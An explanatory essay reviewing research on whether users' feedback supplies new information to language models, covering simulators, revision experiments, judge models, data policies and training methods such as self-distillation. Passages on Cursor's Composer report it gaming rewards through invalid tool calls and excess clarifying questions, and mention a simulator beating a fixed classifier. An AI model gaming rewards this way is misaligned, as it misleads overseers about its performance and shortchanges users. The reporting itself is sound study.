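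More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating people. When Zhou and colleagues tried to correct GPT-5-mini by describing the differences between simulated and human users in its prompt, some of its habits became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks. *TRACER* (2026) lists much the same signs of a simulated user in other customer-service dialogues: too much information at once, too much cooperation and no typos.

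Training on real messages helps more. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) first trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write the users' side of conversations, using a collection of about 200,000 real conversations with chatbots. They then rewarded it for conveying an assigned goal and for writing messages that a classifier could not distinguish from real ones. Within 75 steps, the simulator had learned to get past a fixed classifier with longer messages and fewer turns, so they retrained the classifier every 25 steps.

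The trained simulator passed the naturalness test in 71.8% of conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model that was just asked to act as a user, passed in 10.2%. Only 46.2% of the trained simulator's conversations were natural, conveyed most of the goal and ended properly, but the best earlier simulator's rate was 14.1%.

Real messages thus supplied something that prompting a stronger model did not. GPT-5.6 Sol may still have learned how hurried people type, since its post-training may have made such writing unlikely without erasing the ability. The test also favours the trained simulator somewhat, because two of the three classifiers learned what real users sound like from the same collection of conversations as the simulator did.

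These comparisons omit the part of feedback that is hardest to predict, which is what the user wants. The simulators received the user's goal in writing, as did the people in Zhou's study, who were acting out a script. A real customer's goals and tastes come from the customer's own life, and someone has to tell the simulator what they are. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports that giving a simulator a profile of the user it was imitating raised the correlation between its ratings of AI assistants and those of real users from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring, and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. The profile helped because it contained information about the person that the model did not have.

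### Revising with and without the message

The most direct test is to withhold the feedback and see whether the model can fix the answer without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this in their planted-error experiment, in which Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B revised damaged answers with and without a simulated user's correction. The 500 original answers came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and were mainly about programming and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash planted four kinds of error in separate copies of each answer, producing 2,000 damaged answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that was shown the correction, judged whether each revision had fixed the error.

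The table shows the percentage of errors fixed.

| Planted error | Example | Gemini 3 Flash, without | Gemini 3 Flash, with | Qwen3-8B, without | Qwen3-8B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect reversed | Raising interest rates caused the high inflation | 86.6 | 97.2 | 52.6 | 78.9 |
| Crucial detail left out | A command deletes all users instead of only inactive ones | 85.0 | 94.9 | 47.5 | 79.1 |
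| Name or item swapped | numpy in place of pandas | 85.1 | 94.8 | 47.4 | 83.1 |
| Logic reversed | Install only if the user is *not* an administrator | 88.5 | 95.5 | 49.4 | 82.1 |
| Average | | 86.3 | 95.6 | 49.2 | 80.8 |

(For Qwen3-8B, the paper's main text gives averages of 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. The averages in the table are the ones that follow from the four rows.)

The corrections in the table explained how to fix the error, for example by saying that X causes Y, not the reverse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried two weaker kinds of message on 100 questions for each type of error. One identified the error without correcting it, as in "I think you mixed up cause and effect." The other was just "Nope" or "Wrong."

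When the message identified the problem, the average repair rate was 92.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 65.9% for Qwen3-8B, a few points higher than when the message gave only a verdict. Adding the solution to the message raised the rate by less than 3 more points for Gemini and by 15 for Qwen. The larger model mostly needed the problem identified, while the smaller one often needed the solution too.

An appendix breaks down Gemini's results for the weaker messages, with somewhat different totals, presumably because it covers only the questions used in this part of the experiment. Gemini averaged 81.7% without feedback, 84.9% with a bare verdict, and 90.9% when the message identified the problem. The verdict raised the repair rate by about 6 points for three types of error but lowered it from 84.8% to 79.6% for reversed causes. With 100 questions per type, the drop could be chance, or a model told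 only that it is wrong may sometimes change the wrong thing.

Real conversations were harder. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 complaints and corrections from public collections of chats, leaving out the personal ones. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of the issues without the user's message and 89% with it. Qwen3-8B resolved 26% without it and 53% with it.

By this measure Qwen, the smaller model, gained more than Gemini, 27 points to 19, but it also had more failures to fix. Feedback eliminated about 63% of Gemini's remaining failures and only about 36% of Qwen's. The stronger model needed people less often but used their help better. If that pattern continues, a growing share of user messages will be redundant as models improve, but the rest will be no less valuable.

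### How far to trust these rates

Don-Yehiya and colleagues scored revisions against the feedback itself. One revising model had seen the correction and the other had to guess it, so the first had some built-in advantage. This measure is reasonable for planted errors, because the correction identifies the actual error and the right fix. In real conversations, it measures whether the model did what the user asked. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken, a model that gives in counts as having resolved the issue.

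The human checks reflect this difference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the automatic scores with people's judgments using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but 0.24 for real conversations, on a sample of 63. If the person and the model each answered "fixed" 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% of cases by chance. A kappa of 0.81 would then correspond to 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.24 to 68%.

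Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the benefit of feedback was overstated, because random mistakes by the scoring model would make the difference between revisions with and without feedback look smaller. One-sided mistakes, such as crediting a revision because it echoes the user's words, could overstate the benefit. The sample is too small to show which kind dominated, so the 70% and 89% are rough estimates.

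The planted errors have a different weakness, which is that Gemini 3 Flash wrote the simulated corrections after seeing the original answer and planting the error itself, so every message was accurate and to the point. Real users often can't say what is wrong, and those who try may be mistaken. These rates therefore measure how much feedback helps when the person giving it knows the answer. The same model also served as the larger of the two revisers, which may have made its own messages easy for it to follow.

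The creative-writing part of the experiment shows how the measure can go wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also altered answers to 250 creative prompts but left them out of the main results, because in 41% of the ones they checked the alteration hadn't made the answer wrong. With these included, Gemini's repair rate was 77.1% without feedback and 96.9% with it, which implies rates of roughly 59% and 99% on the creative prompts alone. Much of that gain probably comes from feedback to undo an arbitrary change that no reader would have called an error. Such feedback is new to the model, but following it doesn't necessarily improve the story.

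### The judge's blind spot

Developers usually don't know in advance what is wrong with an answer, so they often use another model to choose the better of two. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro do this without showing it the feedback. On the real conversations, it chose Gemini 3 Flash's revisions made without feedback in 55.4% of cases and those made with feedback in 32.5%, and rated the rest as ties. For Qwen3-8B's revisions, the figures were 51.8% and 35.0%. In both comparisons, the judge more often chose the revisions that had resolved fewer of the users' complaints.

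This needn't be a mistake when both revisions fixed the problem, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues limited the comparison to cases where only the feedback-informed revision fixed it. In real conversations, the judge preferred the fixed answer in 34% of 215 cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of 274 for Qwen3-8B. With planted errors, it did so in 54.6% of 205 cases for Gemini and about 81% of 574 for Qwen.

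One experiment tested the hypothesis that a model has trouble recognising a correction it couldn't have made itself. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, again only pairs in which the revision written with feedback had fixed a planted error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback. Qwen3-8B, judging its own pairs, chose correctly 67.6% of the time, 13 points below Gemini's overall rate.

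Style seems to contribute as well. Revisions made with feedback contained more changes of substance and less polishing than those made without it. In one follow-up, Gemini 3 Flash revised answers a second time after polishing them without fixing them in the first round. The judge preferred the second revisions made without feedback to those made with it, by 57.3% to 28.9%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that users' messages may therefore contain a signal that is missing from the models' weights and that a model couldn't learn from its own output or another model's. Their data make this doubtful for the planted errors. In a simpler check, the judge compared each original answer with its damaged copy and chose the original in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the type of error. Even if all its failures had fallen among the 205 hard cases for Gemini 3 Flash, it would have chosen the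 original in more than three quarters of them. When it compared two revisions of the same answers, it was right only 54.6% of the time. The judge generally had the information needed to identify the damaged answer as worse, but it apparently missed the error or gave it too little weight when the two answers differed in many other ways.

The same check isn't possible for real conversations, because they have no undamaged original. The 34% figure also depends on the scoring that people often disagreed with. In effect, it measures how often Gemini 3.1 Pro's choice without the user's message contradicted its scoring with the message. Some of those contradictions may be errors in the scoring rather than the choice. The researchers didn't have people make the same choices, because a small trial showed that the answers were too long and their subjects too varied for annotators to judge reliably.

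### Whether the blind spot explains an earlier negative result

This work was partly a response to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which found that users' messages were a noisy signal for training. Liu and colleagues collected answers that had drawn complaints in two large sets of real conversations. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new versions of each answer, one given the old answer and the complaint and the other given only the original request, and a reward model scored both. In the first set, the version informed by the complaint beat the other 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't. The pattern in the second set was similar.

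Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback was useful and that the reward model failed to recognise the improvement. That could explain part of the 19%, but another part needn't involve any failure by the model. A reward model that sees only a request for a pasta recipe has no basis for preferring a vegan one, and may reasonably score it lower for leaving out the cheese. In that case, a low score for a response that follows the feedback shows that the feedback was new, since nothing in the request predicted it.

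The 48% is harder to explain this way because the reward model was given the complaint, though it may have been too weak to use it. The comparison was also uneven because the informed version began from the old answer, which in the first set usually came from a much weaker model, while the other version started fresh. Any benefit from the complaint had to make up for a worse starting point. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this by starting both revisions from the same flawed answer.

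Some of the messages counted as complaints may also not have been complaints. Liu, Zhang and Choi used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in the conversations. When they tested it on conversations they had labelled by hand, only 61% of the messages it identified as feedback were feedback, and it missed almost two thirds of the actual feedback. The feedback may therefore be "noisy" as much because of how it was collected as because of what users wrote.

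They also trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the new answers. Compared with training on the answers written from scratch, using the informed answers improved scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, in three of four cases. It lowered them in all four cases on WildBench, which has longer and more demanding requests. In the worst case, the score was 31.8 instead of 51.7. The blind spot doesn't easily explain this. The benchmark questions were new, so there was no particular complaint for the judge to overlook. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that the models had learned to look for unspoken wishes, which hurts when the instructions are already clear. (Real complaints can help on this benchmark too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, raised a model's WildBench score by about 3 points by training it away from answers that users had complained about.)

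The proposed reconciliation is therefore only partly convincing. It gives a good reason to distrust comparisons in which a model that hasn't seen the complaint judges whether answering it was an improvement. But it doesn't show that training on the same messages would have worked with a better judge, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models.

If judge models do overlook corrections they couldn't have made, two comparisons of human and AI labels may understate the value of the human ones. In both *RLTHF* and the study by Banerjee and colleagues, a model decided which training data had produced the better answers, so any human contribution it couldn't recognise would not have counted. The early parity results that relied on human raters avoid this problem, although an outside rater doesn't know what a particular user wanted either. For personal feedback, the best judge would be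 the person who wrote the complaint, comparing both revisions without being told which one had used the complaint.

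## How conversations with users become weight updates

A user who complains is rarely available to judge the next model, but the complaint often stays in the developer's logs. Several large developers now train on these logs or reserve the right to, and researchers have published methods for doing so.

### What developers collect

OpenAI may train its models on what individuals type into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. On the Free, Plus and Pro plans, sharing is on by default, and OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains how to switch it off. Opting out keeps new conversations out of training, but if the user then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.

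In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Users refuse by turning off a toggle in a pop-up window, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8 to choose. The company keeps the data for five years if users agree and for 30 days if they don't. Users can opt out later, but their data stays in models the company has already trained and in training runs it has already started, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?*

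Google trains on Gemini chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on, and human reviewers read some of them. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers judge whether answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub has since April 24, 2026 trained on inputs, outputs, code snippets and related context from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out.

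OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub don't train on business customers' data by default, though facts like the state of a company's staging server would often come up on business accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic also try to filter personal or sensitive details from the chats they do use. Both practices probably keep out some of the information most likely to be new to the model's training data.

None of the four companies explains in these policies how a conversation becomes a weight update. They don't give the share of chats they use or say whether a user's reply serves as text to imitate, a label or a reward. Google comes closest, but the better answers it describes come from its reviewers, not from users. There is also little evidence that training on conversations helps. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports GitHub's claim that training on data from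 Microsoft employees led users to accept more of Copilot's suggestions. Published research and one unusually open company provide more detail on how such training can work.

### Rewriting the answer with the complaint in view

The most direct approach is to have the model correct its answer, then train it to give the corrected version first. Jin and colleagues call their version of this reinforcement learning from human interaction. When a user's reply contains feedback, the model uses it to rewrite its earlier answer. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewrite over the original. The training prompt stops before the user's reply, so the model has to learn to give the better answer without seeing the feedback.

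Jin and colleagues also have a language model summarise each user's past conversations in a short profile, called a persona, which they include in the training prompt. The persona allows a second method for requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, they had Llama write new versions of all the assistant's answers. A user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer therefore followed a Llama answer that the user had never seen and that may not have had the same fault.

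The UserEval test held out the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 used each user's earlier history to judge whether that person would prefer the trained model's answer or ChatGPT's original one. The table gives the percentage of wins on UserEval and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of helpfulness, with the AlpacaEval scores adjusted for answer length.

| Training | UserEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
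|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites without the old answer or the complaint | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Rewards that ignore the user's history | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Rewards that use the user's history | 51.3 | 77.9 |

In the second row, the model tried again without seeing what the user had said. That alone produced 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained on UserEval and all but half a point of the gain on AlpacaEval. Before the adjustment for length, the complaint-guided model led by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval, which suggests that on this test the complaints mostly taught it to write longer answers. Ten human judges preferred the guided model's answers to the original Llama's 72.6% of the time, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the complaints from the effect of trying again.

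The method also depends heavily on its filters. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality data. Without these filters, the gain on the user-based test was 2.5 points, about a tenth of the gain with them. The reward model was trained on raters' preferences, so some of the improvement probably came from those raters and not from the users in the conversations.

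The users contributed mostly information about themselves. Training on 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from only 10. On the part of UserEval that measures fit to the individual, adding a persona to the prompt raised the original Llama's score by 1.6 points and the complaint-trained model's score by 7.9. Training had apparently taught the model how to use a description of a person, and the model retains that skill. The description itself is new to the model, but it is only in the prompt, so the model would lose it if the developer stopped supplying it.

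In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems and had a simulated user point to the faulty step, with a message such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human annotators had located the errors. In a ten-step solution, the location would carry at most 3.3 bits. It can be worked out from the mathematics, so it adds no information that the corpus lacks, though it may well have been new to an eight-billion-parameter model. They give no results on these tests for rewrites made without the message, so it is unclear how much the message contributed.

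### Training against answers that drew complaints

The DRIFT method developed by Wang and colleagues needs no reward model. It relies on users expressing dissatisfaction more often than satisfaction. Of about 89,000 ChatGPT conversations, GPT-4 labelled 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. Feedback buttons yield even less, and Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users click them.

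DRIFT uses the ChatGPT reply that a user disliked as the rejected answer. The model in training writes the preferred answer after being shown the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. After a warm-up on 491 conversations in which a revised reply had satisfied the user, two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7 and the 14-billion-parameter version's score from 55.1 to 58.3.

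Wang and colleagues compared this with a method in which Qwen wrote both answers, the preferred one after seeing the complaint and the rejected one without seeing it, so the complaint was the main difference between them. Training on the full dataset with this method lowered the scores to 46.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 51.4 for the larger one. With a smaller set, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.9, about where it had started, and the larger one scored 56.6.

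This casts doubt on the claim that DRIFT works because of what users said. Unlike the others, its pairs also contrast Qwen's writing with that of an older ChatGPT model, so some of the gain may come from moving away from ChatGPT's replies in general, whether or not anyone disliked them. A good test would be to use replies that nobody had complained about as the rejected ones. The weak result for complaint-only pairs also fits Jin and colleagues' finding that their method gained little without filters. Both studies still found an improvement, but neither clearly shows that most of it came from users.

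### Comparing a model with itself in hindsight

The methods so far reduce a user's message to a choice between two complete answers. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the message to score an answer one token at a time. They add the user's reply to the original prompt, with a note that it is a future message the model should use as guidance. The model then goes back over the answer it already gave and computes how likely it would have been to write each token if it had known what the user would say. The score for a token is

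A = ln[p(token | conversation, user's reply, answer so far) / p(token | conversation, answer so far)].

Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers the probability of tokens with negative scores. The updated model's future prompts won't include the user's reply, so the model has to behave as it would have with the reply. In this method, called *self-distillation*, the teacher is the model with the reply in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it.

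In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only". The researchers show the scores as colours, so the probabilities below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Score |
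|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.07 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.51 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| wet | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.01 |

The comma, where the answer should have stopped, gets nearly all of the negative score. "YES" gets a small positive score. The last two words get scores near zero, because once the model has written "YES, water" it will probably finish the sentence whatever the user wants. An ordinary policy-gradient method using a thumbs-down would have given every token the same negative score, including the correct "YES".

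Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this to work. If the model updates on the user's reply according to Bayes' theorem, the teacher is the student's distribution over answers, reweighted by how likely each answer was to provoke that reply. If users also tend to choose replies that are rewarding to them, the average score of an answer equals its reward to the user minus a normalising term.

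But the normalising term also depends on the answer. If one answer were better than another by the same amount whatever the user said next, its reward and normalising term would rise together, and its score wouldn't change. Under these assumptions, the average score is a KL divergence, which measures how much an answer changes what the user is likely to say, not how good the answer is. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are idealised, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

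### What self-distillation achieved

The training data came from 14,000 conversations in WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for containing feedback. These conversations provided about 50,000 replies to learn from. The table shows scores before and after training. The hard prompts are mainly mathematics and coding. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

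| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B after example answers | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

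Most of the changes are small. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of up to about 3.5 points. Comparing two models on the same questions narrows this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues don't report margins for these tests. Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.2 points is too large to attribute to chance, but they chose the learning rate on that model, which may have given it an advantage over the others. Qwen3-4B also got worse on hard prompts, the only clear decline among the four.

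Because the teacher and student are the same network, the teacher has no information that the student lacks, except what is in the user's reply. Self-distillation therefore isolates the effect of users' messages better than training on a stronger model's answers would. The test is still imperfect because the scores apply to logged answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the student could have improved partly by learning from GPT-4's text.

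To test whether the gains come from plain imitation, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers directly. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2. So plain imitation doesn't explain the gains, but selective imitation still could if the teacher tends to score the better parts of GPT-4's answers higher regardless of what the user said.

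Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't run the obvious control, which is to pair each answer with another user's message and repeat the training. If the model improved about as much, the content of the messages would not have mattered. They did show token scores for example conversations in which the next message was irrelevant. In one, a user receives a draft email and then asks for 27 times 4. The scores were close to zero, though occasionally slightly positive. This is encouraging, but small scores in a consistent direction could add up over 50,000 replies.

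A run on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations comes closer to a control, since fewer of those contain feedback. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose by 1.4 points instead of 2.6, and its score on hard prompts fell slightly. We would expect this if feedback caused the gains, but the differences are again within the likely margin of error.

The personalisation experiments give stronger evidence that the model retained something users told it. Qwen3-8B played a user who wanted short, casual answers suitable for beginners, and commented on summaries by Qwen3-4B. After 50 comments, or about three updates to the weights, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. After 200 comments they won more than 95% of the time. The test requests were new and the comments were no longer in view, so the preference had to be in the weights. When the simulated user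 switched to the opposite preferences, the model switched as well. In another run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones, though only over 1,500 interactions. (Whether such lessons survive much longer training is a separate question.)

The corpus couldn't show which preferences the simulated user had, so the feedback in this experiment was new in all three senses. But it contained very little new information, because the profiles varied along only three two-way choices (concise or detailed, casual or professional, beginner or expert), and three bits are enough to identify one of the eight combinations. Qwen3-4B could already write in all of these styles. The same model also played the user and judged the results, which probably made the preference unusually consistent and easy to learn.

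These results don't show that self-distillation can teach a model facts. Better scores on AlpacaEval could come entirely from tone, length and layout. The flat MMLU-Pro scores don't rule it out, because users' messages rarely contain answers to exam questions. Testing this would require putting a fact into the follow-up messages and asking the model about it after training.

The method is also likely to have difficulty with unfamiliar facts, because it minimises the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. This divergence is averaged over what the student would write, so tokens the student almost never writes contribute almost nothing to it. Suppose the user's reply contains an unusual product name. The teacher can copy the name and gives it a probability of 90%, while the student gives it a probability of one in a million. At the start of training, the push towards that name is more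 than 50,000 times weaker than if the method minimised the divergence of the teacher from the student. Self-distillation of this kind is therefore well suited to changing the relative frequency of things a model already writes, but poorly suited to adding something it has never written.

### Keeping a lesson to the situations it fits

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example of a different weakness, in which a user receives a draft email and asks for a more formal version. Self-distillation penalises words such as "Hey" and "Quick", so the model becomes more formal when it helps with work emails in future, which may suit this user but not others.

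In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (August 2026), Li, Pan and colleagues try to work out how widely each piece of feedback should apply. They have the model split a user's message into separate points. In their example, one message corrects a fact, points out a length limit, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. The model then compares each point with the original request. A point is a *Fix* if every fully valid answer to that request would have to satisfy it, as with the correction and the length limit. It is a *Spec* if only some valid answers would satisfy it, as with the kitchen analogy. The poem is *Null*, as is anything too vague or contradictory to learn from.

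Two small LoRA adapters are trained on the same frozen model. The first learns only from Fixes, through self-distillation, and changes the model's default behaviour. The second reads the request and the first adapter's answer, then decides whether the answer needs a further refinement of the kind requested in Specs. If so, it writes instructions for a single revision.

On MemoryBench, a test that uses simulated feedback, this raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 49.2 to 55.9 and that of Mistral's Ministral3-14B from 49.8 to 53.2. Ordinary self-distillation on whole messages barely improved Qwen's score, to 49.6, and slightly lowered Ministral's, to 48.7. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral's default behaviour on Fixes and Specs together, it scored 51.1. Separating the two therefore seems to matter, although the full method also revises some of its answers, which the others don't.

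Training the second adapter to leave answers unchanged when they needed no revision was just as important. When every training example called for a revision, Ministral's IFEval score fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, presumably because unnecessary revisions violated instructions that the first answer had followed.

Gains from real users' feedback were smaller. After training on 15,000 real examples, Ministral improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but by about 1 point on new requests from the same source and not at all on MMLU-Pro. A language model that rated the training data found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but 50.4% of the real ones. The difference remained when the researchers matched the two sets by task type. Results from simulated users, including those in the personalisation experiments, may therefore be too optimistic.

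The sorting rule also affects what a model can learn. A Fix is something every valid answer to the original request should have included, so a good enough reader could have worked it out from the request and general knowledge. A Fix can therefore teach the model something new, but it will seldom add information that the corpus lacks. By Li and colleagues' definitions, the remark about port 8080 would probably count as a Spec and stay out of the default behaviour. Of the points Qwen3-8B extracted from the real data, only 19% were Fixes, while 43% were Specs and 38% were Null. Most of the feedback that could carry outside information therefore goes to the adapter that intervenes only occasionally, which must predict from the request alone whether the information applies.

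### A new model every five hours

The studies so far used saved conversations or simulated users. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, trains its coding model Composer on real users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from its interactions with users, and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates all of the model's weights, runs tests to catch anything that has become worse, and releases the new version.

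Speed matters here because rewards are most useful for correcting the model whose outputs produced them. If a cycle took months, the feedback would be about behavior the current model no longer showed. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues say that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. This is consistent with the poor record of simulated users in customer-service experiments.

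In tests that compared versions on live users, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company reported these figures itself and didn't give the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which could have made users happier even if its code was no better.

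Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which Composer exploited its rewards. The first involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor initially discarded any example with an invalid call, so those calls received no reward. On tasks where Composer usually failed, genuine attempts earned bad rewards and became less likely. Because probabilities must add up to one, invalid calls could then become more likely. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

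The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and when the model asked a clarifying question instead, it made no edit that users could dislike. Over time, Composer asked more questions and made fewer edits. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, so no single conversation would have looked suspicious. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward.

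Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to catch than simulated tests do, because people who need working code won't tolerate them for long. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must lead to a better model. But the reward didn't capture that in either of these cases, and Cursor's monitoring detected the problem in the second. The errors came from the rules that turned users' genuine reactions into numbers, and each new rule could introduce similar errors.

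Training carries what Composer learns from conversations into new versions, which serve people who took no part in those conversations. Users' reactions also come from real projects, many of them private, so some must depend on facts that no corpus contains. But Cursor reports that the rewards are noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. Averaging over so many users mainly preserves what they have in common, so one team's preference for pandas would be lost among thousands of teams without one.

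Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Feedback from a team that prefers pandas would then consistently favour it. Even so, if the rewards recorded only which edits the team kept, Composer would have to try pandas before the team could teach it to use pandas.

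## Whether facts and know-how supplied by people stay in the weights

Anyone on a team can simply tell a model that the team uses pandas, which is faster than teaching it by rewarding edits. But the model then has to keep the information after the conversation ends.

### One protocol in three places

Suppose a technician tells a model about a step her laboratory has never written down. The supplier recommends mixing a protein with buffer at room temperature, but in this laboratory the protein clumps unless the tubes first sit on ice for twenty minutes.

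A model's answer depends on its weights and on its prompt, the text it is given. During the conversation, the technician's remark is part of the prompt, so the model can use it immediately. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented facts. Under lenient grading, a small Qwen model answered 4% of questions about the facts correctly on its own and 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt. But when the technician starts a new conversation, the remark is no longer in the prompt, and the model recommends room temperature again.

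Some assistants can also save a note to memory, which software adds to the prompt of later conversations. The technician no longer has to repeat herself, provided the software retrieves the note when it is relevant. The model's weights haven't changed, so a colleague with a separate account still gets the old advice, and the technician will get it again if she deletes the note.

Only training changes the weights. After successful training, the model would recommend ice even when the prompt doesn't mention it, and it would do so for everyone who uses that version, including laboratories where room temperature works fine. The developer also can't find the fact in the weights and delete it the way it could delete a note. A stored note is therefore probably the best choice for this protocol. Training makes more sense for knowledge that applies widely or is too long to put in every prompt.

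Some methods use all three. In Shi, Chen and colleagues' *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that does poorly on a task writes a reflection on what went wrong, drawing on a memory of reflections that helped before. It then tries again with the reflection in its prompt. If the second attempt succeeds, training teaches the model to produce it without the reflection. Shi and colleagues report better results than standard reinforcement learning on reasoning and tool-use tasks, and hope the method will also help agents learn from the people they work with.

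### What new facts do to old ones

Fine-tuning is the obvious way to put the protocol into the weights, but an influential early experiment suggested that it harms the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which facts Google's PaLM 2-S base model already knew. They collected 170 answers to each question, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized question sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other facts.

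The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its test accuracy was usually highest after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and the harm was large. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a fitted line:

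accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, a model should score about 40.6% when it has learned only the known half, and about 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half too. In the worst case, training on unknown facts alone, accuracy on facts the base model had reliably known was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

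They thought the harm arose because training rewards the model for giving answers it has no basis for, which teaches it to guess. Two results supported this. The harm spread to types of question absent from the training data, and it largely disappeared when they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". They concluded that models get their facts mostly from pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts better.

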